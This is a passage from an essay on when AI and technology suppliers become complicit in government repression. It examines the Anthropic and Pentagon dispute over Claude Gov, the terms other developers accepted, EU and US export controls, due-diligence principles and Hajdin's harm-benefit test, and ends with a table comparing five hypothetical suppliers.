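US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, has used dedicated models called Claude Gov. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

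In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. (The one on weapons raises different questions and has little to do with repression.)

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued on Anthropic's behalf that American agencies can legally buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life" for the entire population. In his view, such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent it. He also wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic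 had never objected to a particular operation.

The department held that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses the military may make of its tools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Having to call would be a serious problem during a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise argued that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

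A democratic argument also supports the department. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither voters nor Congress chose Anthropic's managers. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said neither the Pentagon nor a company should be writing these rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the dispute was more about personalities and politics than policy.

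Wanting permission for all lawful uses does not show that the department planned to monitor Americans. An agency may reject a restriction on something it never intends to do, because it doesn't want a contractor interpreting the restriction. OpenAI, which negotiated with the department at the same time, reported that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it.

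On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but accepted that the department was free to choose another vendor.

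The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, upholding the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

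Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic was right about surveillance. The customization test does not help answer that question either, because complicity requires a wrong and no one has identified one here.

### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the day after Anthropic's deadline. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI runs them in the cloud, controls its own safety filters and keeps engineers with security clearances involved. After criticism, the two sides added a term on March 2 that the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons." The term also prohibits deliberate tracking with purchased data, which was Amodei's main example. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such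 as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

Tech Policy Press asked what the words "intentional" and "deliberate" exclude. For example, an analyst searching a large dataset for a foreign agent might also collect information on thousands of Americans. The term also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", so it could either add a limit or restate existing law.

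Google's agreement reportedly gives the company less control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Google said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly complained that the company had no power to veto uses of its AI and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Fortune (2026).

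On May 1 the Pentagon announced further deals with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI. All the companies had agreed to "any lawful use", according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not deprive the department of AI. The refusal may have affected the terms, since OpenAI negotiated its wording on surveillance while the dispute was in the news. But the department might have accepted that wording anyway.

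Legality alone is a weak guide to complicity. South Africa's passbooks were lawful there, so a contract that allowed Polaroid's customers any lawful use would have permitted the passbooks. Legality is better evidence in the United States, where people can challenge surveillance in court and vote out the officials who order it. Amodei's argument depends only on a gap in American law where AI has changed what purchased data can reveal, not on any resemblance to apartheid law.

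### How much control each supplier kept

The three cases only partly fit the common expectation that a camera maker loses control of its cameras after selling them, while a cloud or model provider can still observe how its product is used, refuse service and withdraw access.

| | Polaroid | Microsoft | Anthropic (Claude Gov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted for the customer | No known change to the cameras | A segregated area with extra security | Dedicated models and looser terms |
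| What the supplier could observe | Orders, through a distributor | Amounts of storage and services used | Not the prompts |
| How it could withdraw | Stop supplying film | Disable subscriptions | Stop supplying new models |
| Repressive use | Established | Reported, and partly confirmed by the company | None identified |

Polaroid made the film that its instant cameras needed. Every passbook photograph used up a sheet that somebody had to buy, so the company kept some power over cameras it had sold years earlier, but it had no way to see who was using the film.

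Claude Gov is more like a physical object than an ordinary chatbot is. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and the company gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once it is deployed. A safeguard scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The limits on surveillance existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Before delivering a model, it could still train it to refuse certain tasks, which is presumably why the appeals court was concerned about built-in restrictions.

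A provider's power over its customers therefore depends on how it delivers its product. OpenAI argues that its agreement is safer because it keeps its models in the cloud, where it can check whether the department respects the limits. But a military has good reasons not to let a contractor monitor secret work. Being able to monitor use also makes the contractor more responsible for misuse. If a service misuses a model that OpenAI runs, OpenAI may be able to find out and stop it, whereas Anthropic might never learn of the same misuse of Claude Gov.

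### Continuing to supply after notice

A company that keeps supplying a product after learning of the wrong knows about it and continues to contribute to it, which is enough for complicity on Lepora and Goodin's account. Customization is only evidence of what a supplier knew. So where there is a real wrong and the product makes a real difference to it, continued supply after notice largely constitutes complicity rather than just being evidence of it.

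It also gives better results than the customization test in the clearest cases. It would condemn Polaroid if it had kept selling film to the passbook office after the workers' protest, even without altering a camera. It would not condemn Anthropic for the operations in its threat reports, where it banned the accounts it found. (*Cox v. Sony* rejected liability for knowing and continuing, but that was a rule about copyright.)

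It can be difficult to decide what counts as notice. Suppose a cloud company receives 1,000 complaints a year, each accusing a different customer of persecuting people, and 50 are accurate. If every complaint counted as notice, the company would have to cut off 950 wrongly accused customers to avoid complicity with the 50 who were persecuting people. A complaint should instead require the company to investigate, and whether it must stop supplying the customer should depend on what it finds. By that standard, most of Microsoft's 50 days seem a reasonable time for an investigation, unless staff in Israel already knew. If they did, and their knowledge counts as the company's, Microsoft had notice from about 2022 and kept supplying the customer.

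A company can also avoid learning of repressive use by not looking. It can sell through a distributor, promise never to examine customer accounts, or deliver a model that runs where the company can't see the prompts. Companies often have honest reasons for these arrangements, such as privacy and military secrecy, so the arrangements alone don't prove bad faith. But a rule based strictly on actual knowledge would reward companies for arranging to know as little as possible, just as the customization test rewards them for letting the police customize the product.

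Continued supply is also less blameworthy when the supplier cannot freely stop. Before designating Anthropic a risk, Hegseth warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to obtain Claude without restrictions. A company that supplies a model under such an order is more like a bank teller whom robbers force to help than a willing seller. A threat to cancel contracts is a much weaker excuse, because losing a customer is a normal result of refusing one.

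A notice test also does not apply to every supplier. An open-weight developer can act on what it learns only when it decides whether to release its next model. A company that builds a religion field for the police already knows enough at the time of sale, so no later notice is needed. But for hosted products, what a company did after learning of the use is usually a better guide to complicity than whether it changed the product beforehand.

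### Lifting limits for one customer

A supplier can also adapt a general-purpose model by removing some of its restrictions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to get the model to do the work it needed. This was customization in the ordinary sense, since other customers did not get the same treatment. It was harmless because a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases.

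Lifting a limit is therefore customization for a wrongful use only if the limit prevented that use. Google's reported promise to adjust safety settings on request could lead to either kind of change. Changing a filter so that military doctors can ask about nerve gas would be like the CDC case. Removing a model's refusal to sort citizens by religion, at a government's request, would be very close to adding the religion field to the police database. The model could already recognize believers, but the refusal kept the officer from using that ability.

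Dropping a contract clause that prohibits a use is different because the model stays the same. If the supplier cannot see how the customer uses the model, removing the clause does not let the customer do anything more with it. Removal may still make the prohibited use more likely, since some officials obey contracts, and the supplier loses its grounds for terminating the agreement later. It also shows that the supplier considered the use and decided to allow it, which is evidence of knowledge if the use then occurs.

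Counting lifted limits as customization lets the test cover more of the cases it should, but it also makes it safer for companies that hope to sell to repressive governments never to set limits. Suppose one company trains its model to refuse religious profiling and removes the refusal for an interior ministry. A second company never trained its model to refuse anything and sells the ministry its standard product. The ministry can do exactly the same things with both models, but under the strict test only the first company can be complicit.

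The first company is often worse, because someone there read the request and agreed to it. But the second company's sales staff may have understood the ministry's purpose just as well. If they did, the companies differ only in that the first once had a rule against religious profiling, which is not a good reason to judge it more harshly.

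## Tests based on the buyer, the use and the supplier's care

Governments that control exports decide before a sale whether to allow it, so they cannot wait to see what a supplier does after learning of repression. Their rules depend on the product, the buyer and the intended use. A company can break these rules without being complicit in repression, for example by shipping something harmless without a license. And as Hajdin points out, an arms dealer who complied with every licensing requirement can still be an accomplice to his customers' crimes. But export rules show how lawmakers have tried to separate dangerous sales from ordinary ones without checking whether the product was customized.

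### The European design test

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) controls exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. One category is cyber-surveillance items, which are "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by gathering or analyzing data from computer and communications systems.

Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), an item is specially designed for covert surveillance if that was "the main purpose of the development and design of the product", even when it has other uses.

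Unlike the customization test, the European rule doesn't depend on whom the developer had in mind. Spyware that a vendor sells unchanged to 40 governments is still specially designed for surveillance. But the police database with a religion field might fall outside the definition, because its main purpose is to keep a register of residents, and officers type in what they have learned elsewhere. The European rule could therefore miss the case that the customization test handles best.

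A general-purpose model is almost certainly not a cyber-surveillance item, because its developer built it to write, translate and program for anyone, and its ability to profile believers is a by-product. The guidelines treat older products the same way. A tool that a company uses to monitor its users' traffic might also serve surveillance, but it is not a cyber-surveillance item, because nobody designed it mainly for that purpose.

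Combined systems are a possible exception. Under the guidelines, cameras that only watch the population are not cyber-surveillance items, but a whole system that combines them with AI could be. So a contractor that joined a general-purpose model to software that collects private messages and exported the package to a ministry might need a license, but the company that supplied only the model would not.

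The guidelines acknowledge that people can build interception systems from general-purpose technology, but say that mass interception relies on specific components, such as specialized chips and software. That is a good reason to focus on purpose-built equipment when the task is tapping a phone network, but not when it is reading the intercepted communications, which an ordinary language model can do. The legal definition includes analysis, but only by products designed for surveillance.

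### Rules about the intended use

The regulation also has provisions that depend on the buyer's plans. Listed items always need authorization. Under Article 5, an exporter of unlisted cyber-surveillance items needs authorization if the national authority has told it that the items "are or may be intended" for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. If the exporter is itself "aware" of such a plan, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require authorization. A member state can also require authorization as soon as the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" such a plan.

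The guidelines define awareness as "positive knowledge of the intended misuse", so a theoretical risk is not enough. But under the guidelines, the exporter should also take steps to find out whether misuse is intended. This resembles Lepora and Goodin's view that a contributor can be to blame for what it could and should have known. It also means a company has less to gain from selling through a distributor and asking no questions. It is less clear what happens to an exporter that took no steps and therefore has no positive knowledge.

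SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute that studies arms and conflict, says the guidelines mainly explain when exporters should alert the authorities. The European Commission issued them as a recommendation, so they are not binding.

All of this applies only to products that meet the design test. If the officer told a European chatbot company that he wanted its help finding believers, Article 5 would not require the company to notify anyone, because a chatbot is not a cyber-surveillance item.

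The same regulation has no such requirement for weapons. Article 4 can require authorization for any unlisted dual-use item intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. An ordinary industrial pump would be covered if the buyer wanted it for a nerve gas plant. So European lawmakers already accept that the intended use of an unmodified product can justify controlling its sale. They may have hesitated to extend this to repression because police forces are far more common than nerve gas plants and mostly buy products for ordinary police work.

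Article 9 can apply to unmodified general-purpose models, but only if a government chooses to use it. It lets a member state ban or require a license for exports of unlisted dual-use items "for human rights considerations", with no condition about design. A general-purpose model is probably a dual-use item, since armies use such models too. A government could therefore require a license for selling any language model to particular foreign security services. Other member states would then also have to require one whenever they had told an exporter that its product might be meant for uses that raise human rights concerns.

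Even then, the regulation might not cover a chatbot subscription. Its definition of an export includes sending software or technology abroad electronically or making it available there. Sending a model's parameters to a customer abroad would count, although exemptions for material in the public domain might protect free releases. A hosted chatbot's parameters stay on the provider's computers and the officer receives only answers, so it is doubtful that the provider has exported any software. Export law therefore suits a model that the supplier hands over better than one that the supplier can still monitor and switch off.

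The regulation has a similar gap for training. It controls technical assistance, including instruction and advice, only for the weapons-related uses in Article 4, so it would not cover a workshop that taught foreign police to monitor believers with a chatbot. The customization test would cover the workshop, because the company running it would have adapted its service.

### The American chip rule

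In November 2026 the United States adopted an export rule for advanced AI chips that depends mainly on the customer. The chips it covers may be identical to those in an American hospital's data center. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export the chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that gives "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

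The rule still applies after the sale. If a data center bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving a Chinese company on this scale, the operator needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. A customization test has no equivalent requirement, because it depends only on how the supplier adapted its offer. The rule also exempts one kind of use, the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies, which the bureau considers less threatening to national security.

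The rule has little effect on the police office that writes dossiers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies above 12 million in total processing performance, a measure of computing power that export regulators use. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so reaching the threshold takes roughly 760 H100s. An office could run an open-weight model on a small fraction of that number.

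Nor did its drafters have dissidents in mind. They list the dangers of advanced AI in the wrong hands as weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyberattacks, theft of algorithms, and "weaponized disinformation". A government's persecution of its own citizens is not on the list. The announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits on chip shipments by renting computers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

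As a test of complicity in repression, the rule would therefore be too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. It applies to a Chinese company that trains models for hospitals, but not to the interior ministry of a repressive country that is under no American embargo. This is a reason not to copy the rule as a test of complicity, though not a criticism of the rule itself, which has a different purpose.

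The rule could indirectly reduce or increase repression. If Chinese developers fall further behind, Chinese police will have worse domestic models, but an American chatbot would then offer more net uplift to any police unit that managed to get access to it. The rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 regulation that the government never enforced, including its export category for AI model parameters.

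A buyer-based rule designed for repression would name security agencies instead of whole countries. The Council of the European Union's guidelines go partway by treating a buyer's obvious relationship with a government that has a record of repression as a warning sign. Such a rule would be easy to apply to a contract with an interior ministry, but much less effective against an officer who pays by card or the Chinese users who reached Claude and ChatGPT through VPNs. The consultant in Mali was probably a private individual who would not have been on any list.

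Hajdin has a different worry about rules that depend only on the buyer. He thinks a ban on all dealings with the perpetrators of international crimes would treat them as less than human. His argument is more convincing for food and medicine than for chatbots, but it still means a list of forbidden buyers needs exceptions for some kinds of goods.

### Due diligence

Another approach is to judge the care a supplier takes. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should look for harm connected with its business and act on what it finds. John Ruggie, whose 2008 report defined corporate complicity for the council, also drew up these principles.

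The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights distinguish between companies that cause harm, contribute to it, or are only "directly linked" to it through their products and business relationships. A company that causes harm should stop. One that contributes should end its contribution and use whatever influence it has to reduce the remaining harm. A company that is only linked to the harm is not expected to repair it, but should still use any influence it has. If it has none, it should consider ending the relationship.

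These categories do not depend on customization. In the running example, the police cause the harm and the database company contributes to it. A chatbot company that has taken reasonable care and knows nothing about the officer is probably only linked to the harm. If the company finds out and does nothing, it has arguably begun to contribute. Unlike a test of complicity, these categories can give a supplier duties before anyone can fairly call it an accomplice. However, the principles are not binding, and a company can publish a human rights policy without refusing any customers.

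In 2020, the US State Department issued guidance applying the principles to surveillance. The guidance is for American companies whose products a foreign government could use for surveillance, even in ways the seller never authorized, so it can cover a general-purpose product. It advises companies to examine what the product can do and how the government treats its citizens, write safeguards into the contract, and give people a way to report misuse after the sale. It is voluntary, and it suits a negotiated government contract much better than an anonymous subscription.

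The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices are more explicit about general-purpose systems. They cover practices that the EU's AI Act bans, such as using biometric data to infer a person's religion. Under the guidelines, providers of general-purpose systems should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable banned uses, and exclude those uses in their terms. A provider can therefore fall short of the guidelines even if it adapted nothing for the user.

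This is close to what the objector wants, but it would not protect the believers in the example, because the officer infers their religion from what they write, which is not biometric data. The Act also mainly concerns AI systems sold or used in the EU, and it exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

The Council of the European Union's export guidelines give the most practical list of checks. An exporter should determine whether its product is a cyber-surveillance item, consider how a buyer could misuse it, examine the buyer and any distributors, and act on the results, if necessary by stopping the activity. Warning signs include marketing that mentions covert surveillance and reports that someone has misused a similar product. A third is that the buyer could use the items to "set up, customise or configure" a system already known for abuse. That sign would fit a coding model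 that helps a user extend a police surveillance platform, although the guidelines formally concern only cyber-surveillance items.

How much checking is reasonable depends on its cost and its effect on customers' privacy. Suppose a provider has ten million subscribers and its software flags one account in 1,000 each month as possible surveillance. At 15 minutes per account, reviewing all 10,000 would take 2,500 hours a month, the work of about 16 full-time employees. A large AI company could easily afford that, while a startup with the same number of free users might not. Innocent customers would also lose some privacy when reviewers read their conversations.

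### Hajdin's weighing of harm and benefit

Hajdin argues that criminal courts should consider more than the size of a contribution. His proposal covers generic goods and services, which he defines as standardized ones that a company offers to many customers without customizing them for anyone. An unmodified chatbot fits this definition.

He first argues that the legal threshold for a "substantial effect" is very low in practice. Tribunals have accepted supplying fuel, standing guard and "identifying a victim as a member of the targeted group" as enough. (The officer's chatbot does the last of these.) In his view, the help need not even be used in the crime, because raising the risk of the crime can be enough. But if so little is required, nearly everyone who does business with a criminal regime has had a substantial effect on its crimes, so something else must separate accomplices from ordinary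 traders.

Hajdin doesn't think customization or causal closeness can determine whether assistance amounts to complicity. Money is about as generic as assistance can be, yet it may increase a regime's ability to commit crimes more than a shipment of weapons does. He would have courts compare the harm done by the assistance with the social benefits of the cooperation, and define complicity as "a contribution that is more harmful than virtuous."

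How this works depends on the goods and the evidence:

- If a company supplies weapons that the buyer uses in crimes, the benefits will hardly ever outweigh the harm.
- If it supplies generic goods that make the perpetrators more efficient, a court has to weigh the two. The same is true of weapons that the buyer may never have used.
- If it supplies generic goods and there is no clear evidence that they made the perpetrators more efficient, the court should presume that the benefits are greater.

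The presumption comes with a duty to stop once it becomes evident that the company's support "significantly enhances the perpetrator's ability to carry out atrocities". The supplier of an unmodified model would therefore start with the benefit of the doubt and lose it as evidence accumulated. This resembles judging a company by whether it continues to supply after notice, but Hajdin's method lets a supplier argue that continuing did more good than harm.

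One of Hajdin's cases shows how the quantity sold can reveal a buyer's purpose even when the product is unaltered. The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make both textiles and mustard gas. A Dutch appeals court convicted him of complicity in war crimes, reasoning that such a quantity could only be for mustard gas because Iraq had no factories equipped to use it for textiles. Hajdin classes the chemical as a dangerous material rather than a generic one, but van Anraat had not adapted it for anyone. The scale of a chatbot user's requests can also reveal their purpose. Someone who asks about one person's religion may be writing a biography, but it is much harder to explain why someone would upload the posts of 100,000 residents and ask for the religion of each, although a sociologist might do it.

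Hajdin also thinks courts should add up a supplier's contributions over time. He criticizes a decision that cleared Nestlé and Cargill of aiding child slavery on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast, partly because the court treated the companies' money, supplies and training as separate, ordinary business dealings. A month of chatbot service might likewise seem trivial when two years of it would not.

He objects that the judge in the apartheid case never explained whether selling trucks and computers did more harm than good. He does not claim that she reached the wrong results about them.

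It is hard to decide which benefits should count under the proposal. Suppose a police bureau sends its chatbot 10,000 requests a month, 9,000 about thefts and missing people and 1,000 about believers. If a court weighs the account as a whole, the benefit of finding missing people might justify serving it. But if the provider can refuse the 1,000 and answer the 9,000, the good done by the 9,000 doesn't justify answering the rest. A fair comparison would include only the benefits that would be lost if the provider refused requests as selectively as is practical. Hajdin's examples of benefits include the free flow of goods in global markets, which is so broad that it could be cited for any sale.

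Adding up benefits is also risky when the people who benefit are not the people who are harmed. If ten million subscribers each save a few minutes a day, the total is enormous, but it would be wrong to treat it as offsetting the imprisonment of 100 believers. Hajdin would surely agree, since he holds that no security benefit could plausibly outweigh the harm done by arming the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. But his method still needs a limit on how much small conveniences can count when added together.

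The weighing is also hard to predict, because a company has to decide today whether to keep an account, and a judge might weigh the matter differently in five years. The presumption in favor of generic goods reduces this problem, since a supplier with no evidence of harm is safe. The duty to stop is the part an ordinary company could most easily follow.

### Electricity and spreadsheets

The main reply to the objection is that every test other than customization would cover too many suppliers. Police who hunt believers also use electricity, telephones and spreadsheets, and if helping them is enough for complicity, the suppliers of all these things are accomplices. EFF shares this worry about general-purpose tools, though it welcomed the 2023 ruling that lawful uses did not shield Cisco.

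The reply defeats a test based on capability, meaning what a product could be used for. Any model that reads well enough to help a historian of religion can also help the officer, so only language models that read poorly would pass. A test based on actual effect is more reasonable because a model that no police force uses would pass, but the electricity company would still fail. Judge Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi of the International Criminal Court observed that food or utilities could even be essential to an armed group's crimes. She thought that requiring a larger contribution was the wrong way to deal with ordinary assistance. She seems right, since the police could manage without a chatbot much more easily than without power.

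Requiring knowledge excludes many suppliers, including the maker of a spreadsheet program that runs on the officer's own computer. It does not reliably exclude the electricity company, whose managers know about the persecution from the newspapers and know that police headquarters is a customer. To exclude them, the law would have to require knowledge of how the product itself contributes to the persecution. A knowledge requirement also makes the law less clear, because someone must decide how much a company has to know, which employees' knowledge counts, and when a complaint is credible enough to investigate.

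Requiring net uplift excludes most spreadsheets, even when the seller knows how the police will use them, because the police could download a free one. It also excludes a chatbot that is no better for the job than its substitutes. But it strengthens the case against a power company with a local monopoly. Net uplift is the hardest condition for a supplier to apply, because the answer depends on what other products the police could get and can change whenever a developer releases a new model. If two companies can each cite the other's product as a substitute, both may avoid responsibility. Net uplift is therefore better as a measure of how serious a contribution is than as a strict requirement.

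The electricity company mostly escapes responsibility because it has no feasible safeguard. It cannot power the lights at headquarters without also powering the computer that holds the list of believers. A hosted chatbot provider can refuse requests to profile people by religion, investigate suspicious accounts and close them. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse, but users can often undo that training. Feasible safeguards vary with a company's size and with the technology, so a rule about them has to be vague or revised often. A regulator could reduce the vagueness by publishing minimum standards, such as how quickly a provider must review a credible report.

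The last condition is that refusing must not sacrifice too much lawful benefit. Cutting off a police station's electricity would stop emergency calls, and cutting off a prison's would leave the prisoners without heat, but closing one chatbot account usually sacrifices little. This condition requires the same unpredictable weighing as Hajdin's proposal, but many cases involving hosted models will be easy.

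Even with all these conditions in place, a power company could be complicit in unusual circumstances. It would have little defense if it knowingly supplied a secret camp that existed only to hold and torture believers, and could disconnect the camp without harming the prisoners. Few people would find it absurd to call the company complicit in that case. The reply therefore shows that effect alone is a bad test, but not that customization is the only way to limit it.

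The extra conditions make the rule harder to follow. Suppose a company can predict how a court would rule on any one of the four conditions nine times out of ten, and its mistakes are independent. It would predict all four rulings correctly only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. But if complicity requires all four, a company that is sure one condition is unmet knows it is not complicit. A provider that has reviewed its accounts carefully and found nothing need not calculate anyone's net uplift. The companies left uncertain are mainly those that already know a customer is persecuting people, and they can end the uncertainty by refusing that customer.

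### Five suppliers

The differences between these rules are easiest to see when five suppliers' products are used by the same persecuting police force. A database company added a religion field at the force's request. A truck maker sold it standard trucks. Two companies host equally useful chatbots that an officer uses, and one bans him when it discovers what he is doing, while the other keeps serving him. The fifth supplier released an open-weight model that the police downloaded.

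Customization remains useful evidence under the other rules. EFF argued that Cisco had a financial interest in the persecution because it would have earned less from a simpler, less customized product. But a supplier can have such an interest without customizing its product. A chatbot company that charges by the amount of text earns more with every believer the officer profiles, while one that charges a flat fee earns the same from him as from a student.

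In the table, "effect with knowledge" means the supplier knowingly made a real difference to the persecution and could have refused without sacrificing much of value. The buyer-based rule is a hypothetical one that forbids knowingly supplying listed security agencies. Only the first two columns are tests of complicity; the others show whether the supplier broke a rule or failed to take care.

| Supplier | Customization | Effect with knowledge | Buyer-based rule | Due diligence |
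|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database company | Can be complicit | Complicit if the police use the field to find believers | Breach if the force is listed | Fails, because the request itself was a warning |
| Truck maker | Not complicit | Complicit only if it knew the trucks served the persecution and they mattered to it | Breach if the force is listed | Passes if it checked the buyer and acted on credible reports |
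| Chatbot provider that bans the officer | Not complicit | Not complicit | No breach if it did not know who he was | Passes if its safeguards and monitoring were reasonable |
| Chatbot provider that keeps serving him | Not complicit | Complicit | Breach if the force is listed and it knows he belongs to it | Fails |
| Open-weight developer | Not complicit | Usually not complicit, because it does not know who uses the model | Hard to apply, because there is no sale to a particular buyer | Depends on what it could foresee and prevent before release |
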